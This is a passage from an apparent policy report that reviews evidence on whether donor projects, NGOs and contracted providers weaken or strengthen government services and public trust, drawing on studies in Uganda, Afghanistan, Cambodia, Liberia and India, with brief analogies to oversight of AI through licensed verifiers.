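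A more serious weakness would show up in an agency's enforcement record. Officials would find major faults at the largest verifiers and renew their licences anyway, while punishing smaller ones for less. To avoid this, a government could license more verifiers than it needs and let officials impose penalties short of revocation, such as fines. It could also employ enough evaluators to take over testing for a suspended verifier's clients for a few months, which would be easier with 40 than with 23.

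## Did parallel aid structures weaken government services?

Parallel aid structures weakened government services in some places, mainly by drawing away skilled people whom the government could not replace. The best evidence comes from rural Uganda, where the damage depended on whom an aid organisation hired. Country-level studies suggest the same, but are much weaker evidence because donors tend to avoid working through governments that already function badly.

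### Why donors went around governments

A donor can pay money into a government's treasury and let officials spend it through the national budget, which aid workers call budget support. Or it can fund a project it has chosen, such as a road or a malaria campaign, and keep control of the money. Donors in Uganda used to give more budget support than they do now. According to *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* (Nagawa 2026), they disagreed with the government about priorities and worried about democracy and the misuse of funds. After a corruption scandal in the prime minister's office in 2012, many switched to projects, which now account for 78% of the aid that goes through public institutions.

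The project implementation unit for a donor-funded project may have a bank account outside the treasury, follow the donor's reporting rules and pay officials extra for their time. Projects typically last three to five years. The donor can trace its money and show results, but the ministry has to deal with a different set of rules for each donor.

The government also loses track of donor projects in its own ministries. Nagawa reports that Uganda's central government is unsure how much these projects are worth. In 2019 the African Development Bank compared what donors said they had disbursed with what the government said it had spent, and found a gap of $645 million, or 13% of government expenditure.

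Donors can also bypass the state more completely by funding NGOs. The share of bilateral aid that went through NGOs rose from 5% in 2005 to 17% in 2017, according to OECD data in *The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows*.

### An experiment in 127 Ugandan villages

Donors bypass weak states, so parallel aid structures and weak states will occur together even if the structures do no harm. For example, an NGO that opens clinics only where public clinics are failing will always have failing public clinics nearby. A war could also both weaken a government and attract aid organisations.

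Deserranno and colleagues avoided this problem because the NGO they studied chose its villages at random. The figures below come from their June 2021 draft.

The Ugandan government wanted two volunteers in every village to visit families with young children or a pregnant woman, hand out basic medicines and refer people to clinics. Of the 127 villages in the study, it had recruited and kept one volunteer in 73 and none in the other 54. In June 2010 the NGO entered 66 of the villages, 36 of which had a government volunteer. Its workers made similar visits, but they earned about $19 a month selling goods such as soap and fortified oil. The NGO surveyed households just before it arrived and again in December 2012.

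In villages where the government had a volunteer, it lost about one worker for every two villages the NGO entered. The share of households that received care from a government worker fell by 25 percentage points, while the share that received care from an NGO worker rose by 26. Although these villages now had more health workers in total, the share of households that received care from anyone fell by 14 points, or almost a quarter, because the NGO's workers often visited families whom the government's volunteer was already visiting.

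The researchers then grouped the villages according to whom the NGO had hired. The table compares each group with similar villages that the NGO did not enter.

| Before the NGO came | Whom it hired | Households receiving care from any health worker | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government volunteer | The volunteer | Down 24 points | Up 64 |
| Government volunteer | Somebody else | Up 7 points (could be chance) | Down 39 |
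| No government worker | A new worker | Up 33 points | Down 84 |

The supply of skilled labour explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Few people in these villages had much schooling, and even among the NGO's workers only 24% had finished secondary school. The NGO and the government needed the same skills, so in a village with only one suitable person, they both wanted that person. Where a second was available, the NGO could hire them and the village had two health workers. Consistent with this, the villages where the NGO hired the government's volunteer tended to be smaller.

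In villages without a government health worker, the NGO had nobody to hire away from the health service. It found a worker in nearly every village where the government had failed to find one, probably because the NGO paid its workers. But the share of households in these villages reporting that the local school had opened at least once in the past week fell by about 5 percentage points, from 89%. The researchers inferred that teachers' part-time work for the NGO was the cause, but they had no data on teachers to confirm this.

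### Why one worker did less for more money

Deserranno and colleagues offer two reasons why care got worse even though the same person went on working in the same village. In another part of Uganda, the volunteers who applied to the NGO cared more about earning money than those who did not apply. The NGO also paid commission on sales and nothing for health visits, so its workers had a reason to spend their time selling. Separate surveys suggest that the NGO's workers spent about three to five hours a week on free health services, while government volunteers spent about ten.

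So part of the harm to patients came from how the NGO paid people. An NGO that paid for visits might have avoided that harm, but the government would still have lost its volunteer.

The government did nothing to make up for the loss. Local health facilities were supposed to track volunteers who left and replace them, but most were too short-staffed to do either. No national office knew where the volunteers were, so the government could not move people from villages with an NGO to villages without one. The NGO could not easily look up where the government's volunteers were either. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020) report in an earlier draft, *Foreign Aid and State Capacity*, that NGO recruiters said they tried to avoid hiring government workers but that applicants could easily hide their other job.

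### How far to trust the Ugandan results

The random choice of villages makes the overall effect on government care convincing. The comparison between villages where the NGO hired the volunteer and those where it hired someone else is less reliable, because the hiring wasn't random. The researchers adjusted for village size, wealth, distance to clinics and earlier mortality, but other differences between the villages could still have affected infant deaths. The comparison also includes few villages where the NGO hired the volunteer, only 14 to 18 if it did so in 40% to 50% of the 36.

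The sizes of the mortality effects are hard to believe. The estimates imply about 40 infant deaths per 1,000 births in villages with only a government volunteer, about 103 where the NGO hired that volunteer, and almost none where it hired somebody else. The national rate was 66 in 2011. The directions of the effects fit what happened to health care, but the exact numbers are not reliable enough to use in planning a budget.

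The study also covers only two and a half years. The NGO expanded into all the villages after the second survey, so no comparison group remained for measuring longer effects. Over a decade, paid jobs might persuade more people to train as health workers and ease the shortage. In *NGOs v Governments*, a Bocconi University article, Costa quotes Deserranno's advice that NGOs invest more in training where skilled labour is scarce.

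Deserranno and colleagues became more cautious as they revised their study. The first draft, *Aid Crowd-Out* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020), reported that the NGO reduced both the number of government workers and total services in villages that already had government care. In October 2020 they wrote more broadly that foreign aid reduced "state capacity", which they measured by the number of government health workers and the care those workers provided. Their 2025 article still finds that the NGO reduced government health services overall, but it gives equal weight to places with more skilled labour, where the NGO complemented the government. It calls the effects on government capacity "nuanced", which is the fairer summary. Some popular accounts, including the blog essay *The Charity Trap*, still use the first draft.

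Other governments have responded to NGOs by moving money elsewhere. *The Charity Trap* describes a study in Ghana in which government funding fell by 6.8% in the sectors where an NGO worked and rose by 7.4% in areas the NGO did not focus on. Villagers still ended up slightly worse off on a combined measure that included health, education and food security. A government that moves its money hasn't necessarily become less capable overall, and doing so can make sense if the NGO does the job well. The villagers lost out because they had relied on government institutions and the NGO did not provide a better alternative.

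### Officials who stay but change what they do

Donor projects can take officials' time away from government work even if the officials don't leave their posts. Most aid workers in the Ugandan villages had only one employer, but civil servants in the capital often work on donor projects while keeping their government jobs. Nagawa interviewed 64 Ugandan officials between 2019 and 2023, then surveyed 559 mid-level officials in six ministries. Two-thirds of those surveyed had worked on a donor-funded project, and 83% hoped to do so in the future.

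A mid-level official who earns about $370 a month can receive an extra $650 for each night spent abroad. One official told Nagawa that when a project meeting clashed with a department meeting, the project meeting would take priority "because it is the one which has money".

Nagawa used a survey experiment to test how much the money matters. Officials chose between pairs of imaginary projects whose funder, pay and other features varied at random. They then said how many extra hours a day they would work on their preferred project, and how many hours they would take from routine government work. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project that paid an allowance of $10,000 a year than one that paid no allowance. The $10,000 allowance also made them willing to take more time from their government work. Smaller allowances made projects more attractive too, but their effect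 on working hours was too small to distinguish from chance.

When pay and other features were equal, the officials preferred projects funded by their own government to projects funded by China or the US aid agency, USAID. They also strongly preferred projects whose priorities they or their department had helped to set, and projects they could change if something went wrong. But neither kind of control made them willing to work longer hours.

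In a second experiment, officials preferred departments where equally qualified colleagues earned the same, and they most strongly preferred departments where it was easy to work together. Donor projects make equal pay and cooperation harder. Nearly half of the officials said donor funding increased inequality between colleagues because only some are selected for the projects. Yet officials were also more willing to join a department where everyone worked on donor projects.

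This is good evidence of what officials want but weaker evidence of what they do, because the projects were imaginary and people don't always work the hours they say they would. Nagawa also did not measure whether government services got worse as a result. In interviews, though, officials described facing the same trade-off in their actual work. They could put off a government task until next year, but a donor would withdraw its money when time ran out.

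### Many donors and one civil service

In *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*, Knack and Rahman (2007) explain why donors often take staff from a ministry even when this harms everyone who depends on it. In their mathematical model, each donor decides how many government administrators to hire for its projects. It hires fewer if it also funds a large share of the country's other projects, or if it cares about other donors' success.

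Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor could hire an able official away from the roads ministry. Her work would be worth an extra $30,000 to the donor's project, but the ministry would run less well without her, costing the country's projects a total of $100,000. A donor with 80% of the projects would bear $80,000 of this, so it would not hire her. A donor with only 5% would hire her because its share would be $5,000. If twenty donors each have 5%, they all have a reason to hire officials away, and together they can leave the ministry without able staff.

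Knack and Rahman tested the model with an index of bureaucratic quality for aid-receiving countries from 1982 to 2001. Quality declined more where aid was more fragmented, meaning that many donors each provided a small share. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that fragmentation caused the decline. A war or a collapse in government may bring in many donors and also damage the civil service. A country-level index also can't show whether officials left to work for donors or for some other reason.

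Later research hasn't settled the matter. GlobalDev, a blog on development research, describes the scientific support for the claim that fragmentation harms recipients as "only partial and weak". Deserranno and colleagues cite a comparison of countries by Young and Padilla (2019) that found no relationship between aid and state capacity, measured as the ability to collect taxes. That comparison didn't test the effect of fragmentation, because a country can receive a lot of aid from one donor or a little from each of twenty. But it is a reason not to assume that aid generally weakens governments.

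### The promise to close parallel units

Donors knew about these problems and promised to address them. The Paris Declaration's target would have cut the number of parallel units by two-thirds by 2010. Donors also promised to use recipient governments' own systems more and to coordinate with one another.

Terry (2026) writes in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, a policy brief on Nagawa's research, that follow-through on these ideals "fizzled out" as donors kept bypassing national systems and aid became more fragmented. According to Nagawa, budget support rose for a while after 2005, then fell sharply, and donors went back to projects. Better results from projects don't seem to explain the reversal, because Terry reports that budget support achieves development goals about as well as projects do.

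Politics better explains why donors fund separate projects. A donor government has to show voters what their money bought, which is easier with a clinic than with a share of another country's budget. Lee (2022) notes that coordination has political drawbacks for donor governments because they give aid for different reasons. A recipient might prefer one common programme, but a donor that joins it gives up some control over where its money goes.

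Parallel staffing can also leave government services short of workers when the donor leaves. Health Policy Watch's *We Are Going to Die* reports that cuts to USAID funding sharply reduced the number of staff working alongside NGOs at government health facilities in Uganda. The new health agreement between Uganda and the United States includes commitments to raise health funding in Uganda's own budget. The facilities had come to depend on these workers, and Uganda could hire some of them itself if the money arrives.

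### Afghanistan's second civil service

In Afghanistan after 2001, donors paid so many Afghans to do work that a ministry might otherwise have done that the arrangement became known as a "second civil service". Deserranno and colleagues give figures from Dost and Khan (2015) on what different employers paid a driver there:

| Employer | Monthly pay | Multiple of government pay |
|---|---|---|
| Government | $40 | 1 |
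| Small local NGO | $110 | About 3 |
| Large international NGO | $500 | About 12 |
| United Nations or similar agency | Over $800 | Over 20 |

The gap may have been wider for senior staff. Ashraf Ghani, who was finance minister before he became president, said that aid organisations had taken his best people within six months by offering forty to a hundred times what he could pay. A former senior UN official said that government employees moved to NGOs and then to the UN or donor governments' agencies. The official thought the best people should have been moving in the other direction, into senior government posts.

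The pay gap was large in other poor countries too. The UN paid about twice as much as the government for similar work in Timor-Leste, ten times as much in Sierra Leone and forty times as much in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The gap was often largest where skilled workers were scarcest, which is also where the Ugandan study found the most harm.

Such pay plausibly drew staff out of Afghan ministries, but these accounts don't show how much of the damage it caused. The head of an Afghan NGO said that many skilled people had left the country first, and that aid organisations then drew away those who remained in government. Some of those who remained might also have emigrated if there had been no foreign employers. Ghani was describing a problem in his own ministry, and had reason to blame somebody else for it. The pay figures are firmer evidence than his account, but they show only that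 officials had a strong reason to leave.

### Agencies that only look capable

Outside help can also leave a government with an agency that copies the form of a successful one, such as its laws, job titles and organisation chart, but can't do the same work. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail in poor countries, call this "isomorphic mimicry", after the way a harmless snake can be safer if it looks like a venomous one. A government can likewise win money and approval by making its agency look like a successful one.

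Suppose a donor wants a health ministry to buy medicines honestly. The ministry passes a modern purchasing law, opens a purchasing office and trains its staff. The donor can check all three within a three-year project, and reports success. But officials still give contracts to their friends, and clinics still run out of medicine. The reform might make things worse, because the ministry now seems to have solved the problem and has less reason to try anything else.

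Parallel units could encourage ministries to keep some offices only for show. If a donor's own unit buys the medicines, patients won't notice until the project ends that the ministry's purchasing office doesn't function. Officials also learn to show donors what they want to see. One official told Nagawa that a department may reshape a project to match a donor's aims and persuade everyone that it fits "because you need the funding". The project may then deliver only a quarter of what it promised, the official said. Another said that donors' reports determine how officials' performance is judged.

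It is hard to measure how common mimicry is, because a reform can fail for many reasons. Nagawa cites a World Bank programme in Tanzania that tried to strengthen local governments' administrative capacity but did not measurably improve services. The governments may have changed only on paper, or they may have become more capable but lacked the money to do more.

Uganda's village health programme had a rule for replacing volunteers and local offices responsible for applying it, so the government could recover from losing a worker on paper, but not in practice. This probably wasn't mimicry, since the offices were short of staff. An inspector would have had to ask what happened in the last ten villages to lose a volunteer, because the rules alone made the programme look sound.

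## When did outside delivery strengthen government services?

Outside organisations under contract to a ministry improved health care in Cambodia and test scores in Liberia. Access to care also grew quickly in Afghanistan under a similar arrangement. It is less clear whether the ministries themselves became more capable, because no study measured their abilities before and after. Some officials in Cambodia and Afghanistan appear to have learned to manage contracts. In India, the government took over a large programme that a foundation had built.

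Unlike donor projects that bypass the government, contracting requires ministry officials to write the terms, pay the contractors, check their work and decide what to do when they fail. This role, often called stewardship, could make a ministry more skilled even though outsiders treat the patients or run the schools. In Uganda, by comparison, the NGO added to government care only where there were enough skilled people for both.

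### Cambodia

Cambodia came out of its civil war with ruined clinics and fewer than a hundred health professionals. In the late 1990s, it began testing the contracting of health services in nine rural districts with more than 1.25 million people, according to *Cambodia: Using Contracting to Reduce Inequity*. NGOs took over services in five of the districts, all of which had been made eligible by a random draw.

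In two of the five districts managed by NGOs, the NGO could hire, fire and pay staff and buy its own drugs. In the other three, it managed the existing government staff. The remaining four districts kept their government managers and received a budget supplement, according to *Contracting for the Delivery of Primary Health Care in Cambodia*. All nine districts had the same targets.

*Contracting for Health*, by Bloom and colleagues, found that the maternal and child care outcomes named in the contracts improved by about half a standard deviation more than in the comparison districts. Other outcomes barely changed. More clinics stayed open around the clock, staff missed less work and supervisors visited more often. Public spending rose, but households' own spending fell by roughly the same amount when patients switched from unlicensed drug sellers and traditional healers to government clinics.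 *Internal contracting of health services in Cambodia* (Vong, Raven and Newlands, 2018) reported that the contracted districts cost almost twice as much to run as standard ones.

International NGOs managed health services in 11 Cambodian districts from 2004 to 2008, and then the health ministry took back control. *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* links this to a view that the earlier contracts were costly and left Cambodia too dependent on outsiders. From 2009 the ministry turned selected district health offices into "special operating agencies". These were still part of the government but had performance contracts, staff bonuses and more control over their budgets. By 2013 there were 36.

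Contracting did not lock Cambodia into using NGOs, but it is less clear whether the NGOs had prepared officials to take over. Vong and colleagues interviewed 39 managers, health workers, ministry officials and donor representatives in 2013 and heard conflicting accounts. A manager in Memut, a district that Save the Children Australia had run for years, said local staff managed budgets poorly until the contractor taught them. A ministry official said working with NGOs "didn't really help in capacity building". Some local managers recalled having no say over budgets or hiring while the NGOs were in charge, which would have given them little chance to practise.

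The new agencies did better than ordinary districts on antenatal care and vaccination, but these results don't settle the question because the government had picked districts that already performed well and given them extra money. Some of the records are also hard to believe. In one district, the share of births attended by a skilled health worker reportedly fell from 88% to 33% in three years.

### Afghanistan

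Around 2000, Afghanistan had some of the worst health indicators in the world, and scattered NGOs provided most of the care. The health ministry drew up a Basic Package of Health Services, contracted 27 NGOs to deliver it in 31 of 34 provinces, and ran services itself in the other three. The share of people with access to basic care rose from 5% in 2002 to an estimated 77% in 2006, according to figures cited by Vong and colleagues, although poorer households still found care harder to get. The country was also recovering from war and receiving a lot of aid, so contracting may not explain the whole increase.

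Afghanistan's health ministry is the clearest case of a ministry gaining a skill because outsiders delivered the service. It had little experience of managing contracts, so donors paid for a grants and contracts management unit to do it. *Options for delivery of health services in Afghanistan*, by Sabri and colleagues, describes the unit as "elite" and funded by the World Bank. By 2007 the unit could handle most of the contracting process without help. *The role of the private sector in delivering essential packages*, by Siddiqi, Aftab and colleagues (2023), credits it with allowing the ministry to lead the programme nationwide.

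The skill was concentrated in one office, though. According to a briefing by AREU, a research organisation in Kabul, the government still had to make the unit fully part of the ministry and strengthen technical and managerial skills in other essential departments. The contracts also created new providers. The briefing reports that three-quarters of the Afghan NGOs that competed for them had formed since 2001 specifically to deliver the package.

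Salehi and Akseer (2020) report in *Independent Assessment of the Design and Performance of Primary Health Care* that NGOs were still running services in 31 provinces in November 2020. After almost two decades, the ministry knew how to buy health care but had not taken over providing it. That division of labour might have been sensible if funding had been secure, but Siddiqi and colleagues considered the outsourcing unlikely to last because foreign aid for health was unpredictable and increasingly scarce.

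After the Taliban took power in August 2021, donors stopped funding the contracts through the ministry, and UN agencies began paying the NGOs instead. Many clinics could therefore stay open without the ministry's unit, which had depended on donors willing to work with the government. It is unclear how much of the unit's expertise survived.

### Liberia

In 2016 the Liberian government handed the management of 93 public schools to eight private operators (three companies and five charities). The schools had to stay free and could not select their pupils, and the teachers remained civil servants. Most operators received $50 a year for each pupil from philanthropic donors, on top of the roughly $50 the government already spent.

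Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz (2018), in *Outsourcing Service Delivery in a Fragile State*, compared these schools with similar ones that a random draw had left under government management. They tracked pupils from the previous year's enrolment lists, including those who later moved elsewhere, so an operator could not improve its results by removing weak pupils. After one year, scores in English and mathematics were 0.18 standard deviations higher, about what a pupil in an ordinary school would learn in 0.6 years.

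Romero and Sandefur (2019), in *Beyond Short-term Learning Gains*, returned after three years and found that the gains had levelled off.

| Difference from ordinary public schools | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| English scores (standard deviations) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.16 |
| Mathematics scores (standard deviations) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.21 |
| Chance of finding a teacher in school | Up 20 points | Up 7 points (could be chance) |
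| Original pupils still enrolled in any school | Up 1 point (could be chance) | Down 3 points |
| Operators' average spending per pupil | About $300 | $119 |

Costs varied widely between operators. In the first year, the charity Street Child reported spending about $48 per pupil and the company Bridge International Academies $663. In their 2018 draft, Romero and colleagues considered the programme poor value compared with many education projects elsewhere, even at the target of $50 per pupil. The published version, *Outsourcing Education* (2020), describes outsourcing more favourably, as an apparently cost-effective way to use new money to raise test scores, but says that some operators' harmful behaviour makes the overall benefit hard to judge.

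Bridge caused much of the trouble. It negotiated its own agreement with the government instead of competing for a contract, and the limits on how many teachers it could remove were only agreed verbally. It removed 74% of the teachers in its schools, along with pupils from overcrowded classes. Public teachers were almost impossible to fire, so those it removed either moved to other public schools or drew their pay without working. Bridge's pupils may have gained partly at the expense of children elsewhere.

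Most of the pupils Bridge turned away in the first year found places at nearby public schools. The later fall in enrolment, which was also concentrated in Bridge's schools, had other causes. Bridge had closed the secondary grades at three sites, so some older pupils may have had no nearby school to move on to. Operators may also have more strictly enforced a national policy requiring pregnant girls to leave school until they gave birth.

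The ministry did learn from some of this. It gave all operators the same contract after the first year and stopped letting them cap class sizes. Romero and colleagues suggest that a weak state may find it easier to improve at hiring and managing providers than at running schools. But Liberia also relied on outsiders for some of that work. A British charity, Ark, helped with the bidding and contracts, and the non-profit Social Finance has administered the grants since 2017.

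The programme lasted longer than many aid projects. It survived a change of government in 2018 under a new name, as Devex reported in *What next for Liberia's controversial education experiment?* Social Finance's *Improving educational attainment in Liberia* (2022) reports more than 480 schools in the programme and credits it with prompting reforms to the teachers' payroll. In 2024, after philanthropists had provided over $40 million, the ministry contributed some of its own budget, according to Precious Buxton, who runs the Liberian branch of one of the operators. Social Finance and the operator both have an interest in the programme's success. The ministry's contribution is good evidence that the government wants the programme, but it doesn't show whether officials can manage it without help.

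### Kenya

Officials can also learn from NGOs without contracting with them. In *Allies or Adversaries*, Jennifer Brass used surveys and interviews with officials, NGOs and citizens to study how government and NGOs worked together in Kenya. She found that the boundary between state and non-state organisations had blurred, and that public services were very slowly becoming more accountable. A 2016 chapter on administrative capacity describes government and NGOs growing more alike as civil servants learned from how NGOs worked.

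This is nearly the opposite of isomorphic mimicry, where an agency only looks capable. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both a government office starts to resemble the organisations around it. Brass's interviews help distinguish them because they cover what people did at street level as well as what was on paper. But we can't tell from the interviews how Kenyan officials would have changed without NGOs.

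### Handing a programme to India's government

In 2003 the Gates Foundation started Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in six Indian states for sex workers, men who have sex with men, transgender people and people who inject drugs. It paid for about 200 local projects, which NGOs and community groups ran outside the government's system. The foundation planned from the beginning to hand Avahan to the government, according to *From me to HIV*, a study of how these communities experienced the handover.

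The handover took place in three rounds. Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*, studied it as it happened. In the first round, in 2009, the projects had only one to three months to prepare. Government contracts arrived months late, and some projects ran short of cash and condoms. In one state, officials told the projects' former support organisation to stay away.

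The foundation waited two years before the next round. It appointed managers for the handover, built up reserves of condoms and medicines, and arranged for the old supervisors to keep helping afterwards. Projects had about six months to prepare in 2011 and nine in 2012. The share of project managers who said the handover went smoothly rose from 79% in 2011 to 93% in 2012, even though the last round covered 70% of all projects.

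The projects kept reaching about as many people as before for at least six months. But 63% had their budgets cut, and about 30% ran out of condoms or medicines in the first few months. People who used the services felt that the programme had narrowed to testing and treatment and neglected community activities.

Most managers who noticed a change in supervision or data use thought the government had improved it. Such evidence about a state's own ability is rare, but these managers now depended on the government for their contracts. The foundation had also paid for units to help state governments manage such projects, but Bennett and colleagues did not evaluate that work.

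India had advantages that many countries lack. By 2009 its government was funding about 1,200 similar projects and had promised to quadruple its HIV spending. It also had to take over only the funding and supervision of Avahan, because mostly the same NGOs kept doing the work.

### What a ministry needs to stay in charge

Four conditions recur in these programmes: the power to choose and replace providers, money for supervision, measurements that the government controls, and a planned handover. Only the importance of choosing providers well has experimental support. The evidence for the rest comes from before-and-after comparisons, interviews and the judgement of people who ran the programmes.

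The Liberian experiment was in effect eight small experiments, since each operator had its own comparison schools. After three years, five operators had raised scores by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and three had made no difference. A ministry that could move schools from the weak operators to the strong ones would greatly help its pupils.

Liberia did not do this consistently. In 2017 it assigned 43 more schools to Bridge and four to Stella Maris, which had never taken control of its original schools. By 2019 the ministry planned to expand with the best-performing operators, according to Devex. Nobody has tested whether the threat of losing a contract makes operators work harder. Contract limits on removing teachers may have helped, because departures did not noticeably increase under the operators that had them. But the government did not assign contracts at random, so those operators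 may have behaved differently from the others even without the limits.

Part of the case for funding supervision comes from Cambodia, where it was poorly funded. A four-person ministry team was meant to visit the special operating agencies every quarter, but a ministry official said it went twice a year, sometimes with only one member. Team members received $20 a day for a visit, while a doctor who stayed in the capital could earn $300 from one private operation. Provincial health departments had no specific budget for their own visits. Afghanistan's experience with its contracts unit suggests that money can solve this problem, but no study has compared well-funded supervisors with poorly funded ones.

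Cambodian officials also knew that clinics sometimes invented patients to reach their targets. In Bati district, inspectors began taking a clinic's list of pregnant patients in the morning and looking for the women in their villages that afternoon. A manager said staff then "didn't dare to make false report". Cambodia later set up a government agency to check claims for poor patients' care, a job previously done by an international firm. The World Bank's *Cambodia Health Equity and Quality Improvement Project Fact Sheet* presents the transfer as a way to make the system last. That judgement is reasonable, given the Bank's long experience of such projects, but it doesn't show that the transfer had this effect.

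A ministry that leaves measurement to others can miss problems in its schools, as happened in Liberia. Outside researchers discovered the rise in dropouts, and a journalist revealed that one operator, More Than Me, had concealed the extent of its co-founder's sexual abuse of pupils. The abuse took place before the programme began.

The best evidence for planning a handover comes from India, where the same foundation and government handled it badly at first and then, after longer preparation, did it well. Bennett and colleagues do not claim that the longer preparation caused the improvement, since trust between the two sides had also grown.

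Even a planned handover can go wrong at a late stage. In Mozambique, donors helped build a data system that two state institutes ran together. *From External to Local* reports that one of them, which provided the provincial staff and vehicles, unexpectedly withdrew from daily operations during the transition. The other had no comparable provincial network and took many months to work out how to run the system alone.

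## Do people trust the state less when others do its work?

Studies of foreign aid have rarely found that people trust their government less when outsiders run its services, and a few have found that people trust it slightly more. Most were done in Africa and South Asia, and they concern things people wanted and could see, such as clinics and roads. None examined a private body that inspects companies, so they are only indirect evidence about AI oversight.

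### Losing credit or gaining it

According to one theory, governments earn loyalty by providing what people need. Citizens pay taxes, the state builds clinics with the money, and citizens keep paying because they benefit from the clinics. Political scientists call this exchange a fiscal contract. If an NGO builds the clinic instead, people may decide that the state does nothing for them and pay less willingly, which leaves the state with less money for services that could regain their loyalty.

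The rival theory is that people credit the state for bringing in outside help. An NGO often needs officials' cooperation to work in a district, and villagers may thank the councillor who seems to have persuaded it to come. In *Can Donors and Non-state Actors Undermine Citizens' Legitimating Beliefs?*, Sacks (2012) expects this where citizens believe the government is essential to obtaining and managing that help.

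### Ugandan villages with and without an NGO

Springman (2022), in *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision*, tested these ideas in Uganda, where researchers had chosen at random which villages would get health workers from the NGO Living Goods. The government ran a similar programme everywhere. Springman surveyed 1,477 people in villages with and without the NGO.

People in villages with the NGO were more likely to prefer NGOs to the government as service providers, but they trusted the government about as much as other people did. The two groups differed by only 0.02 on an index of trust, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. The programme's real effect may be somewhat larger than these figures, because only about half the people in villages with an NGO health worker knew they had one.

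Uganda's president benefited most politically. *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision* concludes that citizens see NGOs as a resource that powerful politicians control, and that they reward whoever they think allocated it. This finding is less certain than the one on trust because, before adjustment for differences between respondents, the president's extra credit was clear only in a subsample of 547 people.

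A few answers fit the first theory better. People in villages with the NGO thought the government spent less on care in health facilities, and they gave health a lower priority among the problems the national government should address. But they were more satisfied with the government's own health volunteers, even though Deserranno and colleagues found that an NGO could hire such volunteers away. Springman asked about so many things that some of these differences could be due to chance. If the lower priority for health is real, people can keep trusting a government while asking less of it. A legislature could then neglect an AI agency without seeing public trust fall.

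### Telling people who paid

Many people don't know who pays for a service, so researchers can also test the theories by telling some of them who does. Dietrich and Winters (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy*, described an HIV/AIDS programme to a sample of Indians and told only some of them that it had foreign funding. This information made no detectable difference to people's opinion of their own government.

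In Bangladesh, learning about American funding for health clinics slightly increased people's trust in the state. Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters (2015), in *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy*, interviewed 2,294 people across the country and showed them a one-minute video about the Smiling Sun health clinics, which the United States had helped to fund since 1997. About half saw a version with USAID's logo, and interviewers then told them that the United States had given the clinics more than 4.5 billion taka (about $57 million).

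Few people learned from the logo who funded the clinics. Of those who saw it, 24% named the United States as the main funder, compared with 11% of those who didn't. But after the interviewers explained the funding, people expressed more confidence in their local government and thought politicians were less corrupt. Their confidence in the national government did not change.

Confidence rose most among people who had used the clinics (0.26 points on a three-point scale) and people active in politics (0.22 points). Non-users and the politically inactive showed no clear change. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the first two groups either liked the clinics or knew how hard it is to get foreign money, and credited local officials with securing the money.

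A sanitation experiment, also in Bangladesh, supports this explanation. Dietrich and colleagues report that Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak found more support for local government where people received subsidies to build sanitation facilities. When people learned that the money came from an NGO and that local officials had played no part, their support returned to its original level. If outside provision made the government look useless, support should have fallen further.

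In Uganda, learning that foreigners had paid for a project and an NGO had carried it out reduced support for politicians only where their offices had little capacity to oversee aid. Voters seem to have considered what their politicians could plausibly have contributed. If so, a government that can supervise outside help has a better claim to credit for it.

### Do people still pay their taxes?

People can say they trust a government and still refuse to pay taxes. Sacks analysed a 2008 survey of 26,513 people in 19 African countries. Those who thought that donors, NGOs and international businesses did a lot to help their country were more willing to defer to the tax department. Respondents' opinion of this help was not linked to their willingness to defer to the courts or the police. These are correlations, and people who think well of donors may simply think well of tax collectors too.

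In Sacks's doctoral dissertation, *Credit or Blame*, by contrast, people who credited donors and other non-state bodies with providing services were more likely to report evading taxes. Both results could be right. Someone may think donors help the country without thinking that donors, rather than the government, run the local clinic. People may also accept that the state has the right to tax them and still evade taxes.

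In *China and the African State*, Blair and Roessler (2016) studied people's opinions and also watched them decide whether to pay. In Liberia, they surveyed 193 residents of the city of Gbarnga and 18 people in each of 36 villages. Some respondents heard that China or the United States provides Liberia with roads, schools and hospitals, and can do so even if Liberians don't pay their taxes. They also heard that the foreigners might waste money or mistreat workers. Although the message gave people a direct reason to think taxes pointless, it did not make them feel less obliged to pay.

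In Gbarnga, other participants heard similar descriptions and then played a game for real money. In each of ten rounds, a player received up to 200 Liberian dollars (about US$2), reported an amount anonymously and paid 25% tax on it. One player in ten was audited and had to pay a fine of 100 if they had hidden income. Someone who hid all 200 would save 50 in tax and pay an average of 10 in fines, so players who reported honestly had some motive besides money. Those who had heard about foreign aid were about as honest as those who had heard nothing.

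Small samples can miss modest effects. Blair and Roessler calculated afterwards that they would have needed about 32,000 players to confirm the tiny gap they observed between the group that heard about China and the group that heard nothing. Statisticians disagree about the value of such calculations, but *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy* (Blair and Roessler 2021) provided better support by adding data from six African countries. It again found little evidence that aid reduces a state's legitimacy, and some signs that aid increases it.

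The one exception was opposition voters in the Liberian villages, who felt less obliged to pay taxes after hearing about American aid, possibly because they already thought the president was too close to the United States. Blair and Roessler had not planned this comparison and treat it cautiously, but it suggests that an outsider's help may reduce support for a government among people who distrust both the government and the outsider.

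People can also blame their government for what outsiders do. In 2013, striking workers at a Chinese-run iron mine in Liberia complained of "modern slavery". They were angry with the company, and with their own government for signing the agreement that let it operate.

### Why fairness can matter more than delivery

Most of these experiments looked at who provides a service. In *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?*, Mcloughlin (2014) argues that even delivering services itself does not automatically make a state more legitimate. The effect depends on what people expect from the state, whether they can tell whom to credit or blame, how providers treat them, and whether they consider the service impartial and fairly shared.

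On this view, the fairness of a decision can matter more than how much the state delivers. If a government opens twenty clinics and people believe that officials put them all in their own home districts, it may lose support in the rest of the country, while a government that opens ten after public hearings might gain some. Fair decisions can also lose the state some support. GSDRC's *Service delivery and legitimacy*, a guide to the research, notes that giving services to previously excluded groups after a war reduced the state's overall gain in legitimacy. Groups that had been doing well may see the new arrangement as a loss.

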